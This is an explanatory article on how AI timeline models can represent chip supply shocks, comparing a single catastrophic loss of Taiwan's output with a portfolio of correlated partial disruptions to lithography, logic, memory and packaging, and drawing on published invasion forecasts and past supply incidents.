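# Many correlated chip supply shocks or one catastrophic loss of Taiwan: how AI timeline models can represent supply disruption

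## What are the two ways of putting chip supply shocks into an AI timeline model?

An AI timeline model gives a probability distribution over the date when AI reaches a given milestone, such as being able to do all of a software company's programming. Most use computing power, or "compute", as a main input. The compute comes from specialised chips, and a handful of companies, mostly in East Asia, make nearly all the chips' main parts. A war, an earthquake or an export ban could cut the chip supply and delay the milestone.

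Forecasters can model chip supply shocks in two ways. A single-catastrophe model treats supply disruption as one rare, severe event, usually the loss of Taiwan's chip output. A portfolio model treats it as a set of more likely, partial shocks to several inputs (memory one year, packaging or materials another), with stated correlations between them. No published timeline model seems to implement a full portfolio, so the portfolio numbers below are illustrative.

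### What a timeline model produces

A good example is the *AI Futures Model* (2025) from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. In each run of its Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each uncertain parameter and calculates when the milestone arrives. The arrival dates from many runs form the distribution. A tenth of the runs reach the milestone by the 10th percentile, half by the median (the 50th percentile), and nine tenths by the 90th percentile.

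In December 2025 Eli Lifland, who worked on the model, adjusted its output by judgement to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", an AI that could replace the whole coding staff of a leading AI project. His 10th percentile was mid-2027, his median mid-2032 and his 90th percentile 2085. The median is five years after the 10th percentile and more than fifty years before the 90th, so the distribution has a long late tail. With a distribution this skewed, a change in assumptions can move the 90th percentile by decades while barely changing the median, so the median alone is a poor basis for comparing two ways of modelling supply risk.

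Those dates have since changed considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. This roughly means that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

These forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, and in August 2026 the AI Futures Project had already made its forecasts conditional on progress being as fast as technically feasible. A blockade of Taiwan would not be a deliberate slowdown of AI, and it is not clearly a technical limit either, so modelers who want to include that risk have to add it explicitly.

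The effect of losing chips depends on how tightly a model ties AI progress to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) ties them very tightly. It measures progress by the time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that AI agents can complete at a given reliability. It derives that the time horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of compute, so halving compute growth halves time horizon growth. If compute growth slows from about 2028, as OpenAI's own spending projections imply, the model has AI completing month-long tasks at 50% reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. The derivation depends on assuming that compute for experiments, and not the labour of human or AI researchers, limits how fast algorithms improve. This rules out AI speeding up its own development on a fixed number of chips.

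AI progress depends less on chip supply in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models how long agreements to restrain AI stay verifiable. In that model, the pace of capability progress is proportional to the square root of research compute, so quadrupling the chips doubles the pace. The AI Futures Project lists limits on chip production among the factors that could slow its trend, but in most of its simulations, software accounts for the majority of progress.

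### From lithography machine to data centre

An AI chip begins with lithography, in which a machine uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and ASML in the Netherlands is the only company that sells EUV machines commercially. ASML (2026) puts its capacity for standard EUV machines at around 65 this year, plans to add 30% for 2027, and is looking into another 30% for 2028. Euronews' *ASML posts record €11.7 billion in sales* (2026) reports that the company warned in October that its planned supply will still not fully meet AI-driven demand in 2027 and 2028.

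Chip factories, or fabs, also use up blank wafers, light-sensitive coatings called photoresists, and gases such as helium and neon. Japanese firms lead in both wafers and photoresists. A fab stops production when it runs out of photoresist, but if ASML stopped delivering machines and parts, existing fabs would keep running for as long as they had spare parts, and the cutoff would limit expansion.

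*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), by the AI data research group Epoch AI, covers the next three stages: logic, memory and packaging. Logic wafers carry the processors that do the computing. Today's leading AI processors are made with what the industry calls 5 and 3 nanometre processes, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's supply, mainly in Taiwan. Analysts often put TSMC's share of leading-edge capacity at about 90%, and Epoch AI uses a range of 85% to 95%.

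Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), citing the research firm TrendForce, gives a lower figure: TSMC had a record 72.5% of the contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung had 5.9% and China's SMIC 5.4%, according to 蘇 (2026), *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王*, which used the same data. These are shares of revenue and include older kinds of chip, so they understate how much AI depends on TSMC.

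High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Three companies make almost all of it. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) puts SK Hynix at 50% of the HBM market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung at 33% and Micron at 18%. The first two are South Korean and Micron is American. These shares can shift quickly. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung 15%.

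Memory has also become the most expensive part of an AI chip. Epoch AI estimates that the four leading US designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) spent $22 billion on chip components in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025, and that HBM accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

Advanced packaging then joins processors and memory in one unit. TSMC also dominates this step, with a process called CoWoS that sets the parts side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring. TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI estimates from industry reports that it was 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, with 90,000 to 110,000 expected by the end of 2026.

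AI chips take very different shares of these supplies. In 2024 and 2025 the four designers used about 11% of the world's leading-edge logic wafers, by Epoch AI's estimate. By late 2025 they were using roughly 80–85% of CoWoS capacity and nearly all HBM. If logic wafers run short, AI chip designers can outbid phone makers for them, but there are almost no other HBM buyers to outbid. Logic therefore has more slack, meaning how far the supply available to AI chipmakers can fall before it limits their output. That slack is probably shrinking, since Nvidia's next generation moves to the 3-nanometre process and TSMC's 3- and 5-nanometre lines were already full in the second quarter of 2026.

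Finished chips must then be installed in servers, and the servers in data centres with networking, cooling and power. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to *AI 2027*, projected in April 2025 that the world's AI data centres would need 29 gigawatts in 2026 and 62 in 2027. Installation relies on many more suppliers than the earlier stages, but a delay in getting power can still leave chips idle, just as a memory shortage can leave processors unfinished.

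An upstream stoppage would take a couple of months or more to affect deliveries, because chips take time to make and companies hold inventory. Epoch AI assumes that a logic wafer leaves the fab about ten weeks before the chip containing it is sold, and that memory and packaging come about eight weeks before the sale. Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory across its whole business in January 2026.

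### The single-catastrophe model

This model needs three numbers. The hazard rate $h$ is the probability per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The share lost, $L$, is the fraction of AI chip output that the event removes. The recovery time $R$ is how long output takes to return to the level it would have reached without the event.

The chance that the event happens within $T$ years is

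$$1-(1-h)^T.$$

An annual hazard rate of 2%, chosen only to illustrate the arithmetic, gives a 2% chance of a catastrophe within one year and about 18% within ten. Forecasters disagree widely about the real rate for Taiwan. The length of exposure matters as much as the rate, because a milestone due next year leaves little time for a catastrophe to happen first.

A Monte Carlo model can include the catastrophe by randomly drawing whether it occurs in each simulated year. If it does, the compute flow (the new chips added per year) falls by $L$ and recovers over $R$. The compute stock (the chips already installed) stays in use because most of it is in data centres far from Taiwan. The model then calculates the milestone date as usual.

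The shape of the recovery needs a decision too. Suppose the event removes all output for three years. If production then comes back at once, the world has lost three years of chips; if it climbs back in a straight line over the same three years, the loss is half that. (Both sums hold normal output constant. In a growing industry the later years weigh more.)

This approach is easy to inspect. A critic who thinks the hazard rate is too high can change that one number and see how the forecast changes. However, every run without the catastrophe has a perfectly smooth chip supply, unless the forecaster has allowed for smaller disruptions elsewhere in the model.

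### The portfolio model

A portfolio model requires the same three numbers for each input, such as lithography, materials or logic wafers: a hazard rate $h_i$, a share lost $L_i$ and a recovery time $R_i$. It also requires two things that a single-event model does not.

The first is a rule for combining losses. When memory and packaging both fall short in the same year, the model has to convert the two shortfalls into one number of missing chips. The rule may use only the loss from the binding input (the one in shortest supply relative to need), or it may add or multiply the losses.

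The other is a correlation structure, which sets how often shocks occur together. Some will share a cause, such as a war or trade dispute that disrupts several inputs or suppliers at once. TSMC's position in both logic and packaging makes such overlaps likely.

Five inputs require fifteen numbers and a combining rule, plus ten pairwise correlations if the forecaster specifies each of them. Someone has to estimate each number, often from very few past events.

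Dean's forecast has part of this structure. It splits chip production into wafers, packaging and HBM, and gives each its own growth rate, with packaging and HBM limiting the growth of chip output to about 1.65x per year. To represent a portfolio of shocks, the forecast would also need to give each input a probability of failing, which it does not do.

A portfolio model can include the loss of Taiwan as one of its shocks. If that is the only shock, the model is a single-catastrophe model.

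### Why the same average loss can give different forecasts

Suppose one forecaster thinks there is a 2% chance each year of losing that year's entire AI chip output, while another thinks there is a 20% chance each year of losing a tenth of it. Both expect to lose an average of 2% of output per year. The table assumes that shocks in different years are independent and that output recovers fully by the next year.

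| | 2% chance of losing everything | 20% chance of losing a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Mean loss per year | 2% | 2% |
| Standard deviation of the yearly loss | 14% | 4% |
| Chance of at least one event in ten years | 18% | 89% |
| Worst possible year | no new chips | nine tenths of normal output |

Over ten years, the event never happens in about 82 of every 100 of the first forecaster's runs, so their dates don't change. The other 18 give much later dates. In the second forecaster's model, almost every run has a shock, two on average, and gives a slightly later date. The first belief therefore mostly lengthens the late tail of the distribution, while the second shifts the whole distribution slightly later. A summary that reported only expected losses would show no difference between them.

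A real portfolio has several such shocks, and how much its forecast differs from a single-catastrophe forecast depends on the answers to three questions.

The effect of simultaneous shocks depends on how the model combines losses. If memory and packaging supply each fall by a tenth in the same year, and neither had any slack, chip output falls by a tenth if the scarcest input limits output, or by a fifth if the losses add.

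Correlation affects how often supply shocks happen together. Two shocks that each have a 20% chance per year happen together in 4% of years if they are independent, and in 20% of years if they always share a cause.

Delay grows faster than the share of chip output lost. If output doubles every year, losing a tenth of it sets production back about eight weeks. Losing nine tenths sets it back more than three years, which is far more than nine times as long.

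## How do forecasts represent the loss of Taiwan as a single event?

Most AI forecasts leave out the possible loss of Taiwan's chips. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) includes it explicitly, under war, in one of the ten probabilities it multiplies together. A forecaster who wants a full model of the loss as a single catastrophe has to find the hazard rate, the share of chip supply lost and the recovery time separately.

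### War as one of ten probabilities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for an essay contest held by the funder Open Philanthropy. They asked how likely it was that by 2043 AI could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they called transformative AGI. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each one given the earlier ones, and multiplied:

$$0.60\times0.40\times0.16\times0.60\times0.46\times0.70\times0.90\times0.70\times0.90\times0.95\approx0.004.$$

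The first five conditions are technical: the right algorithms, fast learning, low running costs, cheap robots, and a massive increase in chip and power production. The other five are that the world avoids derailment by regulation, a slowdown prompted by AI itself, war, pandemics, and economic depression. Avoiding derailment by war is given a 70% probability, with a Chinese invasion of Taiwan as the example of such a war.

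The 0.4% total looks far too low beside the late 2026 forecasts described below. The war estimate is still worth examining, but it has only a modest effect on the total. Without any risk of war, the total would rise from 0.40% to 0.57%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of a severe war by 2042 at 40%, and the chance that such a war would delay transformative AGI beyond 2042 at about 75%. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance that war derails progress, which leaves a 70% chance that it doesn't.

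For the first number, they collected other people's forecasts and leaned towards roughly 30% for a Chinese attack on Taiwan and 10% for a global war. They then adjusted upwards because they expected AI progress to make war more likely. A rival government that saw a US company close to AGI might fear for its exports and military standing, and would have little time to act.

For the second, they argued that even a bloodless takeover followed by trade sanctions would stop the fabs. They quoted Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, as saying that an invasion would leave the company's factories inoperable. The factories rely on constant contact with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, spare parts, engineering software and diagnosis.

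The 70% is therefore the chance that no war delays AGI past one particular deadline, while the chance of no war at all is 60% on Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's numbers. Because the 70% combines the hazard rate, the share lost and the recovery time, someone forecasting a different date can't reuse it. They advised readers who expect AGI within five or ten years to reduce the derailment figures substantially. Spread evenly over nearly twenty years, a 40% chance of war is about 2.6% a year, or 12% over five years.

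In the online discussion of the essay, one reader doubted that AGI could depend so heavily on TSMC, because Samsung was perhaps one generation behind and Intel two. The pair replied that they had assumed a delay of only a few years. Nvidia would have to bid for Samsung's capacity, and Samsung would have to get out of existing contracts. Engineers would then adapt the chip designs to Samsung's process, make new masks (the stencils that carry the circuit patterns) and raise the share of chips that work. Replacing TSMC's full volume would require new fabs, which investors might hesitate to fund while the conflict could still escalate.

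They added that if AGI was otherwise due in the last five or ten years before the deadline, a delay of a few years might have a 50% chance of pushing it past the deadline. The essay's figure is 75%, though that also covers nuclear war. Using 50% instead raises the chance of avoiding derailment by war from 70% to 80%.

How long a delay the 75% figure implies depends on when AGI would arrive without a war. Suppose it would be equally likely to arrive at any time in the last ten years before the deadline, and the war starts early enough to affect all of those dates. A delay of $d$ years then pushes $d/10$ of them past the deadline, so the delay must be 7.5 years to reach 75%. If the arrival dates are spread evenly over only the last five years, the delay must be 3.75 years.

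Another critic argued that because the war condition comes after the one for a massive increase in chip production, its probability should describe a world that has already built many more fabs, where Taiwan would probably matter far less. The pair called this a great criticism and accepted that they might have relied too much on today's distribution of production.

The objection is sound if the new fabs are outside Taiwan. If production grows tenfold and Taiwan keeps the same share, losing Taiwan removes the same fraction as before. Growth so far has not reduced the industry's dependence on TSMC. Its share of contract chipmaking reached a record in the second quarter of 2026, and its packaging capacity grew almost fivefold in two years. But TSMC is also building abroad, so its market share overstates Taiwan's.

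The same critic noticed that the list has events that slow AI down but none that speed it up, such as a government race to build AGI. Adding three events that speed AI up, at 5% each, would raise the total from 0.4% to about 14%. A Taiwan crisis could slow AI down by cutting the supply of chips and also speed it up by persuading governments to spend much more on it. A single-event model that changes only the chip supply leaves out the second effect.

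### Forecasts that leave the event out

In *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explicitly assumed no large-scale catastrophes, no slowdown by governments or companies, and "no significant supply chain disruptions". They didn't give a probability for that assumption when they stated it, so readers would need to find one elsewhere to convert the forecast's dates into unconditional ones.

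In the AI Futures Project's next model, *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), growth in compute and other inputs can slow as chip production, investment or energy approaches its limits. This slowdown is gradual, whereas an invasion would disrupt growth abruptly. Lifland used judgement to move the median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to account for unknown errors in the model and a possible shortage of training data.

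The same post describes two earlier models, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE, and mentions no interruption of chip supply in either. Both models estimate the training compute that AGI would need from comparisons with the human brain. They then divide AI research into many tasks, calculate how automating those tasks speeds up software progress, and combine software efficiency with the growing supply of compute. Davidson's model gave AGI in 2040 with its original settings, and gives the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data. GATE's median settings give 2034.

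In August 2026, the project changed the scope of its forecast dates by making them conditional on progress going as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier supporting material had implied that the dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that they hadn't thought much about this and that some of them had assumed the opposite.

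The new condition excludes government action to slow AI, which was their example, and would also exclude a voluntary pause. They did not discuss war, but the condition would probably also exclude a year in which an invasion has closed most of the leading fabs, because AI development would not be going as fast as is technically feasible. The forecast still includes ordinary limits on how quickly companies can build fabs.

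The project's November forecasts, which put a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, rest largely on a new estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. Extending the recent rate of improvement in a straight line gave a superhuman AI researcher in July or September 2027, depending on how they treated uncertainty. Other simple methods gave dates from late 2027 to mid-2028. Their full model, limited to runs that matched the 1.7-fold figure, gave a median of February 2027.

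Leaving out Taiwan makes little difference to the early part of the forecast because the dates are so close. The project gives a 35–65% chance of AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. If there were a 5% chance of a conflict in 2027, and any conflict would prevent the milestone that year, that range would fall to about 33–62%. The real change would be smaller because installed chips would keep running. The omission matters more if AI progress is slower than expected. At 5% a year, the chance of a conflict by the end of 2035 is 37%, which mainly affects the late tail of the forecast.

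The LessWrong forum post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that forecasters should say when they leave out such shocks, and ideally estimate how likely they are. It mainly argues that many AI scenarios assume a conflict would be about AI, while China has other reasons to act and might do so before its leaders take AGI seriously. In one scenario it cites, China does not blockade Taiwan until 2034, and then only in response to American cyberattacks on its AI projects.

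The post criticizes forecasters for seldom flagging the omission. This is a little unfair to Lifland and Jurkovic, who did flag it, but the post is right about the missing probability. Its case for urgency has weakened since it appeared. The argument relied on some forecasters expecting superintelligence in the 2030s, and the post acknowledged that people confident of an earlier date should give it less weight.

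### How likely is an invasion or a blockade?

US officials think an invasion before 2028 is unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Anti-corruption campaigns have held back China's military readiness, and Beijing hopes that Taiwan's 2028 election will produce a result it favors. China may consider force if the pro-independence Democratic Progressive Party wins that election, especially under President Lai Ching-te.

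*The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war* (Liu, 2026) argues that many observers overstate the likelihood of war. The focus on 2027 comes largely from US intelligence that Xi Jinping had ordered his forces to be ready to invade by then, but that order doesn't mean he has decided to attack.

These recent judgements are in words, and the available numerical forecasts are older. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list forecasts from May 2023 on Metaculus, a forecasting website. These put the chance of an invasion at 5% by 2025, 29% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Separate forecasts put the chance of a blockade at 11%, 35% and 45% by the same years. For each event, subtracting one figure from the next gives the chance that it first happens between the two dates.

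The LessWrong post gives odds from Manifold, a play-money prediction market, of about 22% for an invasion by the end of 2027 and 37% before 2030. The post gives Xi's age as 72, which dates the odds to between June 2025 and June 2026. Its author thought the 22% might be a bit high and had bet against it. In *Formosa*, McGuire and Ottinger report that about 800 forecasters put the chance of an invasion within ten years at 37%. McGuire, who did the analysis, preferred 25%.

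The last column of the table converts each forecast into the constant hazard rate that would give the same total.

| Forecast | Event | Probability | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six superforecasters, July 2021 | Conflict with 100 or more deaths within five years | 14% | 3.0% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion, 2025 to 2030 | 25% | 5.7% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Invasion, 2030 to 2035 | 15% | 3.3% |
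| Metaculus, May 2023 | Blockade, 2025 to 2030 | 27% | 6.1% |
| Metaculus, May 2023 | Blockade, 2030 to 2035 | 15% | 3.3% |
| Manifold, 2025 or 2026 | Invasion in 2028 or 2029 | 19% | 10% |
| Forecasters in McGuire and Ottinger | Invasion within ten years | 37% | 4.5% |
| McGuire's own estimate | Invasion within ten years | 25% | 2.8% |

The superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting contests, answered a broader question than the others. The five-year period they forecast ended in July 2026 without such a conflict, which is only weak evidence for or against a 14% forecast.

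The forecast invasion rates range from about 3% to 10% a year. Much of the spread comes from differences in dates, questions and groups of forecasters. A modeller would do better to try several rates than to average them.

The blockade figures are less reliable, since all of them come from one website and are more than three years old. Adding them to the invasion figures would count some conflicts twice, because a blockade could turn into an invasion. Based on the Metaculus figures, the chance of at least one of the two by 2030 was between 35% and 64%, depending on how likely both were to happen.

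A constant rate also fits the officials' view badly. For illustration, if the risk were 1% in 2027 and 4% in each of the next three years, the four-year total would be about 12%. A constant rate with the same total would be 3.3% a year. That is more than three times the assumed risk for 2027, the year the AI Futures Project expects the most important progress.

On the other hand, if Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are right that advanced AI makes war more likely, the hazard rate should rise as AI improves. A simulation can tie the rate to AI capability in each run. Runs with fast progress would then have fewer but more dangerous years at risk. There is little evidence on how strongly the rate should depend on capability.

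### How much output would stop?

Estimates of Taiwan's share of chip production depend on what they count. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite an industry figure of 92% of leading-edge chip manufacturing for 2019. McGuire and Ottinger use about 70% for advanced semiconductors, a looser category. Neither figure is Taiwan's share of AI chip production, which matters because AI uses logic and packaging in very different proportions.

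Suppose an invasion removes 90% of the world's leading-edge logic. The remaining 10% is close to the 11% that the four big US designers used in 2024 and 2025. If they could buy all of it, and the surviving fabs could make their designs, they would have about nine tenths of the wafers they used then. Neither condition would hold at first, and the designers need more wafers now.

Shifting capacity to AI from other uses would help much less with packaging than with logic, because AI chips already took roughly 80–85% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity in late 2025. If a tenth of the total survived and all of it went to AI, AI chip designers could package only about an eighth of their usual volume. The tenth is an assumption, but on these numbers a forecaster who looked only at logic would badly underestimate the loss.

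Fabs outside Taiwan would help less than their nominal capacity suggests. According to the LessWrong post, the United States would likely keep TSMC's Arizona fab and whatever Intel can produce. But the Arizona fab relies on engineers and suppliers from Taiwan, and AI processors made there still need advanced packaging. Samsung's and Intel's fabs also use some Taiwanese inputs, which could take years to replace. Cyberattacks on the US fabs are also possible, according to the post, although the United States would probably retaliate against Chinese fabs.

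A blockade would have a less predictable effect. The fabs would be intact, but output would depend on how long their fuel, chemicals and spare parts lasted and on whether finished chips could leave the island. The loss might be small if China stopped only some ships, but a complete blockade could eventually cut off nearly all supply, as an invasion would. Because the share lost depends on how complete the blockade is and how long it lasts, a model should not assign it one fixed percentage.

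It also matters whose progress the model tracks. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include a case in which TSMC keeps producing chips but sells them to China instead of to Western AI companies. A US company would lose nearly all its supply in this case, but a forecast of when anyone in the world reaches the milestone should count those chips as still available. In most other cases, China would also lose supply, because it depends on Taiwan for much of its compute.

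### How long would recovery take?

Published estimates of how long the disruption would last differ widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* cites an estimate that other companies would take 20 months to catch up with TSMC. It also cites a discussion in which global microprocessor production falls to early-2000s levels for perhaps 15 years. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate of a "handful of years" lies between the two.

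The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A company could match TSMC's technology in 20 months but still make far fewer chips, because matching its volume is a larger task. The 15-year figure is for replacing Taiwan's whole chip industry, including specialised materials that fabs elsewhere need, which would cost trillions of dollars in total.

The estimates also depend on what happens to TSMC's engineers, because the company's advantage lies partly in their knowledge of how to get a high share of working chips from a difficult process. They could shorten the recovery considerably if many of them escaped and joined other companies. If they were trapped or killed, new fabs might not reach normal output for years after they were finished. Equipment would also limit the recovery, since every replacement fab for advanced chips would need EUV machines from ASML, whose planned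 output already falls short of demand.

The 15-year figure is probably too pessimistic for AI, because it covers chips of every kind and AI companies could outbid most other buyers for the first new capacity. They would still need packaging and memory.

Growth makes the definition of recovery even more important. Suppose AI chip output normally doubles every year, and a war cuts it to a tenth. Rebuilding then triples output every year. Output returns to its pre-war level after

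$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3}\approx 2.1\text{ years},$$

but it catches up with the level it would have reached without the war only after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln(3/2)}\approx 5.7\text{ years}.$$

If rebuilding only doubles output each year, output never catches up. A forecaster who uses a published estimate of the first kind as the recovery time $R$, which is of the second kind, will make the catastrophe look much milder than it is.

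### One event with many severities

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders list more than a dozen ways a conflict could reduce TSMC's output. Taiwan's government, TSMC's own staff, the United States or China might sabotage the fabs, or the fighting might destroy them by accident. Workers might refuse to operate them. Gases and tool parts might stop arriving, or foreign suppliers might disable the software remotely. One of the milder possibilities is that no war occurs, but fear of one discourages companies from investing in Taiwan.

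The table shows how much the details can change the size of the loss. It assumes that Taiwan supplies 90% of AI chip output, each blockade is complete from the first day, and normal output stays constant. Losses are in years of normal world output. The recovery times after an invasion are the shortest and longest published, plus a five-year case between them.

| Course of events | Lost at first | Return to normal | Total loss |
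|---|---|---|---|
| War scare, no fighting | none | not needed | 0 |
| Three-month blockade | 90% | at once | 0.23 years |
| Invasion, fast recovery | 90% | straight line over 20 months | 0.75 years |
| One-year blockade | 90% | at once | 0.90 years |
| Invasion, medium recovery | 90% | straight line over 5 years | 2.25 years |
| Invasion, slow recovery | 90% | straight line over 15 years | 6.75 years |

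Among the cases with any loss, the worst has a total loss thirty times that of the mildest. A one-year blockade does more damage here than an invasion with a fast recovery, so a modeller can't assume that a blockade is always less damaging. The war scare causes no loss in the short run, but fewer new fabs would slow growth later.

Using one average severity hides this range. If a three-month blockade and an invasion with a medium recovery are equally likely, the average loss is about 1.2 years, which matches neither outcome. A better single-event model would draw the severity at random each time the event occurs. It would need a probability for each severity, and forecasters have published much less about those probabilities than about whether China will invade.

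The hazard rate also has to match the severity. A border clash could kill a hundred people and leave every fab running, so a rate based on deaths will exaggerate the risk if the model pairs that rate with a five-year recovery. A rate for invasions alone understates the risk because it leaves out a long blockade.

US involvement would extend the range further. McGuire and Ottinger report a 62% forecast that the United States would intervene after an invasion, and McGuire's own estimate is 50%. McGuire combines that 50% with a 37% chance of invasion and a 5% chance that a US–China war turns nuclear to get a probability of about 0.9% for nuclear war over Taiwan. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a nuclear war could also kill or scatter the AI researchers who live in a few large cities. Data centres might not survive either, so a model that includes this case has to allow for a fall in both the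 stock of installed chips and the supply of new ones.

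## Which partial disruptions belong in a portfolio, and how often do they happen?

Past disruptions are the best guide to a portfolio's hazard rates. Since 2019, at least eighteen events have threatened supplies that AI chips depend on, or similar supplies. Only four clearly reduced a quarter's world production of the affected part by 1% or more, and none reduced a year's production by close to 10%. But most of the events happened when chipmakers had stocks or idle capacity to draw on, and both are now scarce.

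### Shocks and shortages

A supply shock pushes output below what producers had planned. A shortage can also happen while every factory runs normally, because buyers want more chips than the factories can make. A good forecast of chip production already includes limits on how fast capacity can grow, so modelers don't need a separate hazard rate for shortages caused by demand.

The HBM shortage of 2025 and 2026 came mostly from demand. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) reports that makers are expanding capacity for DRAM, the working memory that HBM is built from, and that HBM absorbs most of the increase. A bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and a bit of HBM4, the newest generation, could take nearly four times as much. Each AI chip also needs more HBM than before. Nvidia's Rubin chips carry 50% more than the original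 Blackwell chips they replace.

Rising demand caused two shortages in packaging. Substrates, the small circuit boards underneath packaged chips, were scarce from about 2020 to 2022. More recently, AI demand has made the special glass cloth inside those boards scarce. One Japanese company, Nittobo, makes most of that cloth, so a fire at its plant would be a serious supply shock, but the current shortage doesn't count as one because it comes from demand.

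Shortages matter to a portfolio because they leave less spare supply to replace lost production. In early 2023 the industry had 31 weeks of memory in stock, according to TechInsights' *DRAM Super-Cycle?*, so a fab that lost a week's production could have covered it from inventory. Today even buyers with contracts run short. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the Taiwanese company Team Group cannot get enough memory under its contracts and pays 30–50% more on the open market.

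Forecasts of when the shortage will end differ by years:

- CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*, from an American think tank, cites industry forecasts that it could last through at least 2027.
- Team Group's chief executive expects the worst to last until mid-2027, and supply to match demand in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.
- SK Hynix expects the shortage to last until 2030. Long-term agreements already cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

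Memory sellers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, so their forecasts deserve some skepticism. Willy Shih of Harvard Business School, whom Herbst also cites, expects new fabs to reach volume production in late 2027 or 2028, and points out that new supply has ended every previous memory boom. *Beyond the Memory Cycle* (Howell, 2026) discusses the risk of later overcapacity. A modeller could reasonably assume very little slack in memory supply through 2027, with slack returning at a random date from 2028 onwards.

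### Memory

Strikes are the most topical threat to memory supply. In April 2026 Samsung workers held a rally during a night shift. TrendForce's *Samsung’s May Strike Seen Disrupting Up to 4% of DRAM Output* (2026), which draws on Korean press reports, puts the fall in production during that shift at 18% for memory and 58% for Samsung's contract chipmaking business. Samsung makes about 36% of the world's DRAM, so the direct loss from an 18% fall over one eight-hour shift is about 0.02% of a quarter's supply.

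The union then planned an 18-day strike from May 21. Analysts thought it could disrupt 3–4% of DRAM supply, and restarting the lines could have taken another two to three weeks. If the analysts meant a share of one quarter's output, their estimate equals about half of Samsung's DRAM production stopping for 18 days. Samsung feared a complete shutdown, according to Fortune (2026). JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026) reports that the union held off after a last-minute tentative deal.

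Samsung had a third of the HBM market at the time. If the strike had stopped its lines for 18 days and they had then run at half speed for another 18, the world would have lost about 2.4% of a year's HBM. If production had fallen only by April's 18%, with no slow restart, the loss would have been 0.3%.

The deal encouraged other unions. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) describes demands for similar profit-sharing in other industries. In October workers at Micron's plant in Taoyuan, Taiwan, voted 1,994 to 14 for a strike. They wanted 15% of operating profit set aside for bonuses, compared with about 10% at the Korean companies, according to The Korea Daily's *Micron Taiwan Strike* (2026).

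*Micron's Taichung union deal eases Taiwan DRAM strike risk* (Han, 2026) reports that Micron reached an agreement with the union at its larger Taichung site, but the Taoyuan union kept its plan for a one-day strike on October 22. The strike went ahead and was the first in Taiwan's chip industry, according to *Micron’s Taoyuan workers authorize strike by 1,994 to 14 over bonus demands* (AiSeek, 2026), a news summary that cites Nikkei Asia. Record profits give workers more to bargain for, so strikes may be most likely when customers have the least stock.

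Accidents have reduced production far more than strikes have, though the worst recent ones hit flash memory, which stores data in drives and is not part of HBM. In early 2022, a contaminated material spoiled production at two Japanese plants that Kioxia shares with Western Digital. Western Digital (2022) reported losing at least 6.5 exabytes. Stice, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, estimated the joint loss at 13.5 to 14 exabytes, which was 23–24% of the two companies' output that quarter and 8–9% of the world's. eeNews Europe's *Flash memory price to rise on Kioxia material contamination* cites an estimate of 16 exabytes, or about 10% of world output.

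A power cut at one of the same plants in June 2019 caused the loss of six exabytes of memory, according to IT World Canada's *Contamination incident affects ‘at least 6.5 exabytes’ of SSD memory chips*. That was about 4% of the world's quarterly output at 2022 levels, and a larger share of 2019's lower output.

HBM plants have had near misses. In June 2026, two fires broke out within twelve days in gas rooms at SK Hynix's Cheongju site, where the company is building up its main new source of HBM. Sprinklers put out the second in about ten minutes, according to Borecraft's blog post *Two gas-room fires in twelve days at SK Hynix’s HBM fab*, and SemiMedia found no sign of major disruption. By contrast, after a 2013 fire at SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi, China, Evertiq reported that the company would probably lose at least two months' production, or roughly 260,000 wafers.

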